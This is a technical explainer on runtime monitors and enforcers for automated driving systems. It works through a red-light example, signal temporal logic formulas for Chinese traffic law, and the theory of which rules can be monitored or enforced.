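# Runtime monitoring and runtime enforcement in autonomous driving: what each can and cannot guarantee

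## What a monitor observes and what an enforcer changes

A runtime monitor observes software while it runs and checks its behavior against a written rule. A runtime enforcer can also change that behavior so that the rule keeps holding. Early work on enforcement concerned security policies for ordinary programs, where the simplest remedy is to halt the program. In an automated car, the rule may be a traffic law, and a moving car does not stop when its software halts.

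### The driving system and its messages

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and hardware that does the driving. Apollo, an open-source ADS from the Chinese company Baidu, divides the work among modules. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of nearby objects and the colour of the traffic light. Prediction estimates how each object will move over the next few seconds. Planning picks a trajectory, which is a list of future positions with a speed for each. Control works out the throttle, brake and steering commands that will keep the car on that trajectory. The documentation for Apollo 3.0, an older release, lists several more modules, including localization, which finds the car's position, and CanBus, which passes the commands to the vehicle hardware.

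The modules run as separate programs and exchange messages. Apollo 3.0 used a version of the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common software platform for robots, to carry these messages; Apollo now uses its own framework, Cyber RT. In ROS 2, the current generation of the platform, a module publishes data on a named channel, called a topic, and every module subscribed to that topic receives it. According to ROS 2's *Topics* documentation page, a recording tool is another subscriber, so it copies the data without interrupting the flow to the others. Subscribers generally do not depend on which program published a message, so an engineer can replace a publisher without changing the rest of the system.

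A monitor only observes messages, so it can join as an extra subscriber. An enforcer cannot work this way, because the other subscribers would still receive the original message. Instead, the planner publishes to the enforcer, and the enforcer publishes to control. Control receives a trajectory in the usual format, so its code does not need to change. ROSMonitoring, a tool that generates such components for ROS, supports both approaches. In the version that *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) describes, the generated component can publish a warning when it finds a violation and let the message through, or, with filtering switched on, hold the message back. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) extends the tool to ROS 2 actions, which carry a longer task from request to result and have more structure than a stream of messages. An enforcer for actions has to follow the action protocol as well as enforce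 the rule.

### One trajectory, from planner to brakes

Suppose a car is approaching a traffic light behind a slower car, and the light will turn red. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system that enforces traffic laws on Apollo, works through a plan for nearly the same scene. The stop line is 44 metres away, the light is green, and the plan slows the car gently from 7 metres per second (about 25 km/h).

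| Time (s) | Planned speed (m/s) | Distance to stop line (m) | Predicted light | Steady braking needed to stop at the line (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.01 | 44 | green | 0.6 |
| 2 | 6.13 | 30.66 | yellow | 0.6 |
| 4 | 5.44 | 19.17 | yellow | 0.8 |
| 6 | 5.09 | 8.15 | yellow | 1.6 |
| 8 | 3.89 | −0.75 | red | too late |

The last column is the speed squared divided by twice the distance, calculated from their figures with no allowance for delay. At eight seconds the light is red and the car is 0.75 metres past the line. The other car in their scene merges from the next lane and then stays about five metres ahead; a slower car would leave less room.

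Autoware, another open-source ADS, runs on ROS 2, and its documentation describes how such a plan reaches the brakes. According to its *Planning component design*, a trajectory usually covers ten seconds with a point every tenth of a second, and a separate validation step checks it before it leaves planning. According to the *Control component design*, a trajectory follower then computes a target steering angle, speed and acceleration. A command gate chooses between this command and any from a human operator or the emergency system, and it limits abnormal values such as a sudden steering change. Finally, a converter looks up the brake pedal position that should produce the required deceleration.

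A mechanism can observe or intervene at any of these interfaces, and its position affects what it can observe and change. Between planning and control, it receives the next ten seconds of planned driving and can change the whole approach to the traffic light. Between control and the brakes, it receives only the current braking and steering command. A mechanism there covers faults in control as well as in planning, but the command contains no information about the traffic light, so the mechanism must also subscribe to perception's output to enforce a rule about red lights.

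The existing checks along this path can miss a violation because they check for something else. Autoware's *Control Validator* compares the trajectory the car is about to follow with the planner's trajectory, so a car that accurately follows a bad plan passes. The command gate also lets the commands through, since gentle braking is well within its limits. Apollo's Guardian module, between control and CanBus, can cut off the control commands and stop the car. It acts when Apollo's Monitor module detects a hardware or software failure. In the example every module is healthy, so Guardian forwards the commands and the car crosses the line.

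### Traces, rules and verdicts

A *trace* is the time-ordered record of signal values or events from one drive, such as the speed, the distance to the stop line and the colour of the light at each instant. The table above is also a trace, but a predicted one. REDriver builds its traces from the planned trajectory and the predicted surroundings, so it can check a plan before the car carries it out. The check is only as good as the prediction, and REDriver also assumes that the sensor data reaching the ADS is accurate.

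A *specification* is a driving rule written precisely enough for a program to check a trace against it, often in a formal language such as signal temporal logic. An example, in plain English, is "never cross the stop line while the light is red."

The monitor's output is a *verdict*. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, uses three: true, false, and a question mark for a rule that the observations so far leave open. Four seconds into the example the verdict on the actual drive is a question mark, since the car may yet stop. If it crosses on red the verdict becomes false, and nothing the car does afterwards can mend it. The verdict does not become true while the car keeps driving, because there may always be another red light. (Some rules can never reach a verdict of either kind, which is a matter of the class of property they belong to.)

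Bollig defines these verdicts by what an observer can infer, so "false" requires that every run compatible with the observations breaks the rule. If the monitor receives the car's position but not the colour of the light, crossing on green and crossing on red produce the same observations, and the verdict permanently remains a question mark. The monitor would need another signal to settle it, however much computing power it had.

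### What a good enforcer owes the system

*What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) defines both mechanisms by their outputs. Both take in a sequence of events, but a monitor outputs a sequence of verdicts, while an enforcer outputs another sequence of events, which the rest of the system receives. The paper gives two properties usually required of an enforcer. *Soundness* means that the output satisfies the specification. *Transparency* means that the enforcer changes the original behaviour as little as possible, and in particular leaves a run unchanged if it already satisfies the specification.

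For a run that goes wrong, they offer one possible reading of transparency, that the output should be the longest correct beginning of the input. This suits a program, which can end there, but it suits a car badly. In the example, the longest lawful beginning ends at the stop line with the car moving at about 4 metres per second, and without further commands the car rolls into the junction. An enforcer for driving has to supply commands that the planner never issued, and supply them early. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) includes a small example in which an enforcer rewrites the output of an adaptive cruise controller, which keeps a gap to the car ahead, into a sequence that satisfies a safety property throughout.

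Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an enforcer that permanently holds the brakes on guarantees that the car never runs a red light. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) points out that soundness does not limit how far the enforcer interferes, and that ordinary transparency protects only well-behaved systems. If a planner misjudges one traffic light, it has violated the rule, so ordinary transparency would permit the enforcer to hold the car at walking pace for the rest of the trip. The paper therefore adds *eventual transparency*, which requires the enforcer to stop interfering once the system's behaviour complies with the rule again.

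*Overhead* is the computing time and message delay that a monitor or enforcer adds. Guardian runs on a 10-millisecond timer, so it can delay a control command by up to 10 milliseconds, according to *Guardian 安全守护模块*, a set of Chinese-language notes on Apollo's source code. A car travelling at 7 metres per second covers 7 centimetres in that time. *Intrusiveness* is how often, and how much, an enforcer changes what the ADS would have done. Sun and colleagues account for it by aiming to maximise the gain in compliance divided by the size of the change to the trajectory and commands.

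### Before the violation or after it

Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, sorts the techniques by when they act. In runtime verification, the monitor passively flags what it finds. In runtime adaptation, a violation may occur, and the monitor then tries to reduce its effects or prevent a repeat. In enforcement, the mechanism anticipates a violation and counters it before it occurs.

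At the traffic light, a monitor that follows the actual drive reports a violation only once the car is over the line. The report may be very useful to engineers later, but it comes too late to keep the car out of the junction. A monitor that reads the plan can raise the alarm up to eight seconds sooner, but the car still crosses the line unless something acts on the alarm. An enforcer replaces the plan or overrides the command while the car can still stop easily. By the figures in the table, this leaves about six seconds of comfortable margin. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) stress in their survey, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, that an enforcer cannot pause the world while it decides. They add that an enforcer that steps in only when the observed trace is about to break the rule may be too late to guarantee safety.

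Because an enforcer acts on the car, its false alarms cause unnecessary manoeuvres in traffic, while a monitor's only waste someone's attention. Even a justified intervention can go wrong. According to the notes on its code, Guardian takes over by setting the throttle to zero, centring the steering and applying 25% braking, or 50% in an emergency. This is reasonable on a straight road, but on a bend, a car that brakes with its wheels straight leaves its lane. Similarly, an enforcer with only the red-light rule might speed the car up slightly to clear the junction on yellow, which would satisfy the specification but drive the car into a slower one ahead. Soundness covers only the rules in the specification, which is a good reason to treat the enforcer itself as a critical component. Cassar notes that enforcers often belong to the trusted part of a system, whose correctness the rest relies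 on.

In practice, the distinction between monitors and enforcers is less clear. Falcone and colleagues observe that a verification monitor may run an exception handler when it detects an error, which already modifies the run. Autoware's *Planning Validator* can be either a monitor or an enforcer, depending on a setting. By default it is a monitor, publishing an invalid trajectory unchanged and reporting the fault. Under another setting it is an enforcer and sends the last trajectory that passed its checks, though that older plan may predate the slower car's arrival in the lane. Reports can also affect the run. Autoware's control checkers only issue diagnostics, but these go to the system component, which also produces the emergency commands that the gate can select. It therefore makes sense to classify the whole arrangement. A monitor combined with a handler that brakes the car is an enforcer,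 and it is effective only if the verdict comes early enough for the braking to work.

### One drive or every drive

Testing and proof happen before the car reaches the road. Testers run the ADS through scenarios, usually in a simulator at first, and look for failures. Könighofer and colleagues note that this often reveals the presence of failures and not their absence. Model checking, a form of proof, checks whether the rule holds on every execution of a mathematical model of the system. This gives a much stronger result, but it needs an accurate model, and the number of states to examine grows explosively with the size of the system. Cassar gives this growth as the reason for moving part of the work to run time. Learned components add to the difficulty because their behaviour is hard to predict. Autoware now offers the learned Diffusion Planner as an alternative to its rule-based planner,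 and runs the planning validator after both.

Monitors and enforcers do not need a model of the planner. REDriver, for example, treats Apollo's planning and control modules as black boxes. But monitors and enforcers check only the current drive, so a thousand drives without an alarm do not prove that the planner will obey the rule on the next one. This matters less for an enforcer, because it will also run on the next drive. If it is sound, and the assumptions behind its soundness hold during that drive, the rule holds whatever the planner computes.

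Offline methods can help establish that condition. Bollig notes that engineers typically establish a monitor's correctness by analysis before deployment, even though the monitor itself works online. Cassar suggests splitting a large requirement into parts, so that static proof handles some and enforcement handles others. For the traffic light, engineers might prove in advance that a braking routine stops the car from any permitted speed within a stated distance, and check at run time whether the light ahead is about to turn red.

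## Writing a driving rule so that a program can check it

A driver understands "never cross the stop line while the light is red", but a program receives only numbers and codes for things like speed, distance and colour. Someone has to decide which of these signals stand for "cross" and "red", and over what stretch of time the program should compare them. Researchers often write these decisions in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on signals that change over time.

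### Comparisons, combinations and time

The smallest STL formula is a comparison on a signal, such as speed < 90. The words "not", "and" and "or" combine comparisons, and three further operators add time. *Always* holds if its formula is true at every moment of an interval, and *eventually* holds if its formula is true at some moment in the interval. *A until B* holds if B becomes true at some moment in the interval and A stays true up to then. The program measures intervals from the moment it evaluates the formula, so "eventually within [0,3], speed < 0.5" means that the car almost stops within the next three time steps. "Always" without an interval covers the rest of the drive.

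*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that searches a simulator for situations in which an ADS breaks traffic law. It uses "until" in its formula for a Chinese rule on giving way. At a junction without traffic lights, the formula requires the car to keep its speed below 0.5 until no vehicle with priority is ahead.

"If A then B" is short for "not A, or B". A conditional rule is therefore true whenever its condition is false. For example, a rule about red lights is true whenever the light is green.

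The same formula can also produce a number, its robustness, which measures how far the trace is from a violation. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, give the standard rules:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| speed < 90 | 90 − speed |
| not A | minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
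| always A | the smallest value of A in the interval |
| eventually A | the largest value of A in the interval |

"Until" combines these. For each moment in the interval, the monitor takes the smaller of B's value at that moment and A's lowest value so far. The largest result is the value of "A until B".

Suppose the rule is "always speed < 90", in km/h, and a car pulls away from rest and reaches a top speed of 85. The margin, 90 minus the speed, starts at 90 and falls to 5. The robustness of an "always" rule is the smallest margin along the trace, so here it is 5. If the limit were 80, the robustness would be −5 and the car would have broken the rule. The robustness is the same whether the car drives at 85 for one second or for an hour.

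### Article 38(3), clause by clause

The third clause of Article 38 of China's regulations for implementing the Road Traffic Safety Law prohibits vehicles from passing a red light, but lets them turn right if they do not hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. LawBreaker contains a formula for this clause, and REDriver, from the same group, reuses it with small changes.

"Passing" is not a signal. The formula replaces it with a condition on speed near the stop line, and handles right turns separately. In REDriver's version, slightly simplified:

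```
Stopping:
always ( light = red and (stop line < 2 m or junction < 2 m)
         and not turning right
         → eventually[0,3] speed < 0.5 )

Right turn:
always ( light = red and (stop line < 2 m or junction < 2 m)
         and turning right
         and no priority vehicle or pedestrian within 20 m
         → eventually[0,2] speed > 0.5 )
```

The stopping formula is a fair approximation of the prohibition. The right-turn formula departs from the law in two ways.

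Suppose a car turns right on red into the path of a pedestrian on the crossing. The condition of the stopping formula is false because the car is turning right, and the condition of the right-turn formula is false because a pedestrian with priority is near. A formula whose condition is false counts as true, so the verdict is "satisfied", although Article 38(3) forbids this turn. The program will miss the violation unless another rule in the specification covers it.

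Suppose a car waits at a red light although its right turn is clear. The law allows the car to go but does not require it to. After two time steps, the formal rule nevertheless gives the verdict "violated", because it turns the permission into a duty. The rule is therefore wrong as a statement of Article 38(3), though it makes some sense in a testing tool. LawBreaker also looks for inefficient driving, and the faults it found in Apollo include a car that stays stopped at a green light.

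### Constants that the law does not contain

The authors chose all the numbers in the formula, none of which comes from the regulations, because a program cannot evaluate "near" or "stopped" without a threshold. They describe the numbers as configurable, and small changes to them can reverse the verdict.

In the plan from the previous section, a time step is one second. At eight seconds the light is red, and the car is 0.75 metres past the line at 3.89 m/s, braking at 1.44 m/s². The plan ends there, so the three-second window for stopping extends beyond it. If the car keeps braking at the same rate, its speed falls below 0.5 m/s after 2.4 seconds and it comes to rest about six metres beyond the line. A three-second window then gives the verdict "satisfied", even though the car has stopped well past where it should have waited. A two-second window gives "violated", because the car is still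 moving at about 1 m/s when the window closes.

The distance constant in the right-turn formula also affects which cars break the rule. A car waiting to turn right 1.5 metres before the line breaks it, while a car waiting 2.5 metres before the line falls outside the formula. With a constant of 3 metres, both would break the rule.

The meaning of a constant can also change when someone reuses a formula. LawBreaker measures speed in km/h and REDriver in m/s, but both use a threshold of 0.5. A car approaching the line at 1 km/h therefore counts as moving under LawBreaker's formula and stationary under REDriver's. The test for hindering someone changed as well. LawBreaker counts a pedestrian on a crosswalk as "ahead" within five metres, while REDriver's formula uses 20 metres.

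LawBreaker's formula for yellow lights shows how an invented number can conflict with physics. It requires a car within 3.5 metres of the line to slow to below 0.5 within three time steps. A car 3 metres from the line at 7 m/s would need to brake at about 8 m/s² to stop before it, close to the limit of tyres on a dry road. If a time step is one second, the car can satisfy the formula by braking much more gently, but it would end up about 8 metres past the line.

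### One number from metres, speeds and colours

Because "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger, a robustness of 6 may mean 6 metres at one moment and 6 km/h at the next. Sun and colleagues calculate the robustness of the Article 38(3) formula for the parts of the plan up to zero, two, four and six seconds, and get 42, 28.66, 17.17 and 6.15. Each value is the distance to the stop line minus 2, so it works as an early warning while the car approaches.

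At eight seconds the robustness is 0, the lowest score this rule can give. An equality such as "light = red" scores 0 when it is true and a negative number otherwise, so the rule's condition never scores above 0. The score of "if A then B" is the larger of −A and B, where A and B stand for the scores of the two parts, so it never falls below 0. A car that runs the light at 4 m/s therefore gets the same score as one that runs it at 14 m/s.

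It therefore matters whether zero counts as a violation. Sun and colleagues count it as one, so their program flags the plan. Deshmukh and colleagues count zero as satisfied, and under their convention the same formula would never flag a car at a red light. The colour codes are also arbitrary. In the sample trace yellow is 0, green is 1 and red is 2, so green is numerically closer to red than yellow is.

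### Judging a drive in progress and judging a plan

While the car is driving, the program has only the beginning of the trace. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore calculate an interval that contains every robustness value the full trace could still have. Suppose the limit is 90 km/h, the highest speed so far is 85, and the car cannot exceed 180. The interval then runs from −90 to 5. It contains both negative and positive values, so the verdict is undecided. If the car reaches 95, the interval becomes −90 to −5, and the rule is broken whatever happens next.

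The length of the wait depends on the formula. In the stopping formula, the verdict on the moment the car comes within 2 metres of a red light is still open one second later, because the car may still slow down in time. The verdict is settled two seconds after that.

Some systems need a yes or no sooner and have to choose a default. They can accept an unfinished trace if at least one continuation would satisfy the rule, or reject it if any continuation would break the rule. One second into the three-second window, the first option accepts the car's trace and the second rejects it. *Enforcing Timing Properties in Motorway Traffic* (Bischopink, 2023) uses the first option for a different logic, which describes both timing and the free space between cars on motorway lanes.

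A program can reach a verdict on a planned trajectory at once, but the verdict depends on the forecast. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by checking a rule separately for each action open to the car. In its example, a car travelling at 5 m/s nears the end of its lane and must continue into either a left or a right lane. The rule requires the car always to be more than two seconds from hitting the vehicle in front. In the left lane that vehicle is also travelling at 5 m/s, so the gap stays constant and the choice is safe. In the right lane it is travelling at 2 m/s. By the paper's figures, the gap there is 5.5 metres and closes in about 1.8 seconds, which breaks the rule. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, both choices would pass.

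MakSafe assumes that the surrounding vehicles keep their present acceleration, and states that its verdicts hold only under this forecast. If the slow vehicle in the right lane speeds up, the prediction of a violation is wrong. A "violated" verdict on a plan, unlike one on the actual drive, may disappear when the planner issues its next plan.

Plans also lack some signals. Apollo switches its fog lights on or off only when it generates control commands, so a planned trajectory contains no value for them. REDriver uses a placeholder for the missing value and accepts the plan if some setting of the lights would satisfy the rule. It checks the actual setting once Apollo has generated the commands.

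### How much traffic law fits into formulas

*LawBreaker* identifies 60 rules in the whole of the Chinese traffic regulations that constrain an automated car, and expresses 57 of them in its language. Only 24 could be tested, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway tracks and arrow-shaped traffic lights. The rule that the doors must be closed while driving is easy to write down, but no program could check it from Apollo's messages because the ADS has no sensor for the doors. *LawBreaker* also translates Singapore's traffic laws, and *FixDrive* (2025), which presents a system for repairing the behaviour of automated cars, reuses the specifications for both countries.

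The high count of 57 includes rules that could be expressed only by making choices the legislator had left open. For example, China's rule on flashing yellow lights requires drivers to pass "after confirming safety", so the formula has to define what counts as confirming it. The three omitted rules are even vaguer. Two concern priority on mountain roads, and the third requires drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff.

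Newer projects use language models to translate the rules. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, describes TR2MTL, which converts German rules and rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1, now an old model, could translate 20 rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. German courts had derived all 20 from a single road marking, the solid white line. The model translated 15 correctly when the prompt made it first identify the parts of the rule and describe the scene, and 12 when it had only examples to work from.

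Better models may fix some of these translation failures but not others. Prolog has no built-in operators for time, so the model turned rules like "stop until the light turns green" into static prohibitions. Translating into a language such as STL avoids this problem. But the model also produced conditions like "safe distance" without defining a safe distance, and no translator can find a number that the law does not contain. Laws deliberately leave terms such as "due care" and "reasonable distance" open so that courts can apply them to unforeseen circumstances. Courtesy is even harder to translate, because often no provision specifies when a driver owes it.

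Exceptions cause a different difficulty. One of the German rules allows properly stowed cargo to stick out over the solid line if this avoids endangering traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic. A program can check this only if it can estimate both dangers. Another rule allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases" without listing them. Zin and colleagues found that the model captured many explicit exceptions, but did not consistently establish which rule takes priority when two conflict. Even simple exceptions can be left out, as in LawBreaker's formula for China's rule on junctions without lights, which omits the exception for junctions where a police officer is directing traffic.

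The applicable rules also vary by place and date. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, argue that this makes handwritten formulas hard to maintain. They split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and trained a model to identify the traffic situations that each provision covers. An untrained model found nearly all the right situations, but about four in five of its matches were wrong. For example, it labelled any provision mentioning traffic lights as applying to a junction. With training, about three in four matches were right. Their system then derives requirements in ordinary language, so the thresholds still have to be chosen. The law behind Article 38 may also change, because the *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)* would revise the statute that the regulations implement.

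### A correct verdict on the wrong rule

People usually write STL formulas by hand, which takes considerable skill. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) notes that language models can help but make mistakes, so a person has to check their output closely.

People are not very good at checking whether a formal specification allows only the behavior it should. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 participants a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, with an STL specification for one team's moves. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. They tended to accept specifications that allowed losing plans, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Rewriting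 the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference. Most participants had little training in formal methods, and those with more did somewhat better. The game is simpler than traffic law, so there is little reason to expect reviewers of driving rules to find the task easier.

LawBreaker's search method breaks a formula down into the separate ways of violating it and looks for an example of each. For the Article 38(3) formula above, it gives four: failing to stop near the stop line, failing to stop near the junction, and failing to start a clear right turn at either place. None of them involves hindering a pedestrian, which a traffic lawyer who could not read STL might well notice from the list.

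Neither a monitor nor an enforcer can detect such an error by itself, because both use the formula as the definition of correct driving. With the right-turn formula, a monitor reports a violation by the patient driver but not by the one who cuts off a pedestrian. An enforcer with the same formula allows the dangerous turn. If a car is waiting at a red light with a clear right turn, an enforcer that is sound for this formula must make it move within two time steps.

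## Which rules can be detected and which can be enforced

A program can check any rule written as a formula against a finished drive. Whether a monitor can reach a verdict on the rule while the car is still driving, and whether an enforcer can keep the car from breaking it, depends on the kind of rule. Enforcement also depends on which events the enforcer can control. The theory comes mostly from security research and applies fairly well to driving, except where it relies on holding events back.

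### Safety and liveness

"Never cross the stop line while the light is red" is a safety property, because every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing the car does later can undo it. "Eventually arrive at the destination" is a liveness property. A car could still arrive however long it has been driving in circles, so no finite part of the drive proves a violation. "Safety" is a technical term here, and "Never play music in the car" is also a safety property.

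The usual definition of safety comes from Alpern and Schneider, and Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, restate it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, give the matching definition of liveness. If P is the set of traces that satisfy a rule, the definitions are:

```
Safety:    every trace outside P has a finite beginning u
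           such that every continuation of u is also outside P

Liveness:  every finite trace u
           has at least one continuation in P
```

Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Stop eventually" is a liveness property, but "stop within 3 seconds" is a safety property because the violation is permanent once 3 seconds have passed without a stop. Both formulas for Article 38(3) are safety properties because every "eventually" in them has a time limit.

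Many rules combine a safety property with a liveness property. "Stay below 50 km/h until you reach the depot" forbids speeding on the way, which is the safety part, and requires the car to reach the depot, which is the liveness part. Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule about single traces can be split into one safety property and one liveness property.

Some requirements apply to sets of traces rather than to individual ones. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gives the example of information flow, where whether a secret leaks from one variable to another depends on what the program would have done in other runs. A driving example is "the fleet's average wait at junctions stays below ten seconds." No single drive satisfies or violates this requirement, so a mechanism that observes only one car cannot determine whether it holds.

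### Good, bad and undecided beginnings

A beginning of a trace is *bad* if every continuation breaks the rule and *good* if every continuation satisfies it. The monitor reports "false" for a bad beginning, "true" for a good one, and a question mark for any other. Later events may still change a question mark to "true" or "false". Bauer and colleagues call a beginning *ugly* if no further events can make it good or bad, in which case there is no point in monitoring further.

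By the usual definition, which Falcone and colleagues attribute to Pnueli and Zaks, a rule is *monitorable* if it has no ugly beginnings, meaning beginnings after which no further observation could determine whether the rule is satisfied or violated. Every safety property is monitorable, and so is every rule that something must happen at least once, such as "eventually arrive", which is satisfied as soon as the car arrives. Falcone and colleagues show that any combination of these two kinds of rule with "and", "or" and "not" is also monitorable.

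A car may sometimes ask its human driver to take over. The rule "every takeover request eventually gets a reply" is not monitorable, because after any finite drive the driver may go on to answer every request or may ignore the next one forever. No finite recording can therefore show that the rule was kept or broken. If the driver has to reply within ten seconds, the rule becomes a safety property and a monitor can report every violation.

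A monitor can miss violations of a monitorable rule. Suppose a rule requires the driver to eventually answer every takeover request and forbids the car from sending a second request before the driver has answered the first. If the car sends one request and the driver never replies, the monitor will never report the violation. The rule is still monitorable because the definition only requires that some verdict always remains possible, and any drive could continue with two unanswered requests in a row, which is a definite violation.

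Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues therefore treat monitorability as a scale in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*. At the strong end, a monitor reports every violation, which is possible exactly for safety properties. Further down is the usual definition, under which a verdict always remains possible. Lower still, a verdict is possible on at least one trace. At the bottom, the monitor only has to avoid wrong verdicts, so a monitor that never gives one qualifies. One of their examples translates directly into "never collide, and eventually arrive." A monitor for this rule catches every collision but never catches a car that drives around forever. They recommend choosing the level by the monitor's job. A monitor that guards the input of a critical component has to catch every violation, while a weaker guarantee is enough for one that helps engineers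 look for bugs.

Researchers define monitorability in different ways. Pnueli and Zaks originally defined it for a rule together with one particular beginning. Later definitions require it for every beginning (the stronger sense) or for at least one (the weaker sense). Take the rule "either the car reaches the depot before its first fault, or it keeps returning to the depot forever." If the car reaches the depot without a fault, the rule is settled, so it is monitorable in the weaker sense. If a fault happens first, the beginning is ugly, meaning nothing observed later can settle the rule, so it is not monitorable in the stronger sense. Aceto and colleagues think the weaker sense is closer to what Pnueli and Zaks intended, although the stronger one is more common.

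Falcone and colleagues object to the usual definition for a different reason, that the question mark hides useful information. Suppose the rule is "always stay below 50 km/h, or eventually report to the operator." One car has always stayed below 50, and another has gone faster and not reported. Both get a question mark, although only the first would comply if the drive ended now. Falcone and colleagues therefore split the question mark into "currently true" and "currently false". They also propose defining a rule as monitorable if the verdicts always separate the finite traces that satisfy it from those that do not. They claim that with only true, false and a question mark as verdicts, this definition covers exactly the safety properties and the rules that something must happen at least once.

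Aceto and colleagues call this work "inconsistent" and give the rule "keep returning to the depot forever" as a counterexample. No finite drive satisfies this rule, so there are no satisfying finite traces to separate from the others. The new definition therefore holds automatically and the rule counts as monitorable, even though it is neither a safety property nor a rule that one event can satisfy. The counterexample is sound, and Aceto and colleagues trace the mistake to a lemma in the proof. They also point out that the extra verdicts are provisional. A monitor can always report "currently false", but for some rules it can never reach a final verdict.

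The disagreement has limited importance for driving because all of these definitions count ordinary safety properties as monitorable, and most traffic rules are safety properties once someone has added the deadlines. Drives also end, so a monitor that can observe the end of the trace can then judge any rule about a single drive, including "eventually arrive." That is soon enough for engineers who review drives afterwards, but an enforcer needs the verdict earlier.

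### What halting can enforce

In 2000, Schneider asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it observes each step of a program and terminates the program just before a violation. Firewalls and operating system access checks work this way. Such a mechanism must decide from the current run alone. Because it cannot rely on future steps, it must reject a run that breaks the rule now, even if the next step would have repaired it. It must also make any rejection after a finite number of steps. The rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so these are the only rules that a mechanism limited to halting the system can enforce.

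One of Schneider's examples is a seller who, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except deliver. For a robotaxi, the equivalent would be "once a passenger is on board, drive nowhere except to their destination." A mechanism that can only stop the car can enforce this rule by stopping it at the first wrong turn, but it cannot enforce "take the passenger to their destination", because stopping the car does not get the passenger there.

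The result implies that several halting mechanisms used together enforce all of their rules. It also implies that a mechanism enforcing a strict rule enforces any looser rule that follows from it. For example, a limiter set to 45 km/h also enforces a limit of 50 km/h, but it forbids lawful driving between those speeds.

Schneider saw no obstacle to using these mechanisms in safety-critical systems, whose requirements are mostly safety properties. But he also showed that the converse of the result is false, because halting a program cannot enforce every safety property. His example is a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. Terminating the program cannot enforce this rule, because the seconds continue to pass. If the rule counts the program's steps instead, termination works because no further steps occur.

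This difference matters to anyone who writes rules for a car. Suppose the rule is "the planner issues a stopping trajectory within 30 planning cycles of the light turning red." An enforcer can satisfy it by shutting the planner down in cycle 29, and the car then rolls into the junction without breaking the rule. If the limit is three seconds instead of 30 cycles, shutting the planner down doesn't prevent a violation, because the three seconds still run out without a stopping trajectory.

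### Events that an enforcer can only observe

Basin and colleagues turned Schneider's remark about time into a general theory. They divide events into those the mechanism can prevent and those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. They then compare a security rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure with one that requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request. The driving equivalents are "no lane change for 3 seconds after an alarm" and "stop within 3 seconds of the light turning red."

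Both rules are safety properties, but a halting mechanism can enforce only the lane-change rule. It observes the alarm, counts the ticks and blocks any lane change until enough ticks have passed, without needing to prevent the alarm or the ticks.

No suitable halting mechanism exists for the stopping rule. Suppose the light turns red, three ticks pass and the car is still moving. The car has not broken the rule yet, because it could still stop before the next tick, so a transparent mechanism has to let the trace through. If the next event is a fourth tick, the car breaks the rule, and the mechanism cannot block the tick because it marks the passage of time. The lane-change rule differs because the event that completes the violation is a lane change, which the mechanism can block.

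Basin and colleagues prove that a halting mechanism can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold:

- Every violation is already beyond repair at some event that the mechanism could have blocked.
- A program can always work out whether a finite trace still has a continuation that complies.
- A system that has not done anything yet complies.

A computer can check these conditions before anyone builds the enforcer if the rule is a finite-state automaton or a formula in a temporal logic with whole-number time limits, a relative of STL. The check can take a lot of computation in the worst case, but engineers need to run it only once per rule. No algorithm can check the conditions in every case for automata that can also store an unlimited stack of past events.

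REDriver's stopping formula has the same form as the stopping rule, so halting the ADS cannot enforce the formula. REDriver can try to enforce it by changing the plan.

A real lane change takes several seconds, so the alarm may sound halfway through, whereas the theory treats a lane change as a single event that the enforcer can refuse. If the enforcer blocks the steering partway through, the car is left straddling two lanes. The lane-change rule should therefore forbid *starting* a lane change after an alarm, but let a car that is already between lanes finish or go back.

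### Inserting and suppressing commands

An enforcer in a car can usually brake as well as halt the software. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) sorts events by what the enforcer can do with them. The table translates these categories into driving examples.

| Kind of event | Can the enforcer add it? | Can the enforcer block it? | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
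| Controllable | yes | yes | a braking command from the planner |
| Insertable | yes | no | braking, when a human driver also has a pedal with a direct hydraulic link |
| Suppressible | no | yes | a remote operator's permission to cross a solid line |
| Observable | no | no | a clock tick, a light turning red, another car braking |

Earlier theories classify events differently. Schneider treats every event as suppressible, Basin and colleagues treat each event as either suppressible or observable, and Ligatti and colleagues treat every event as controllable.

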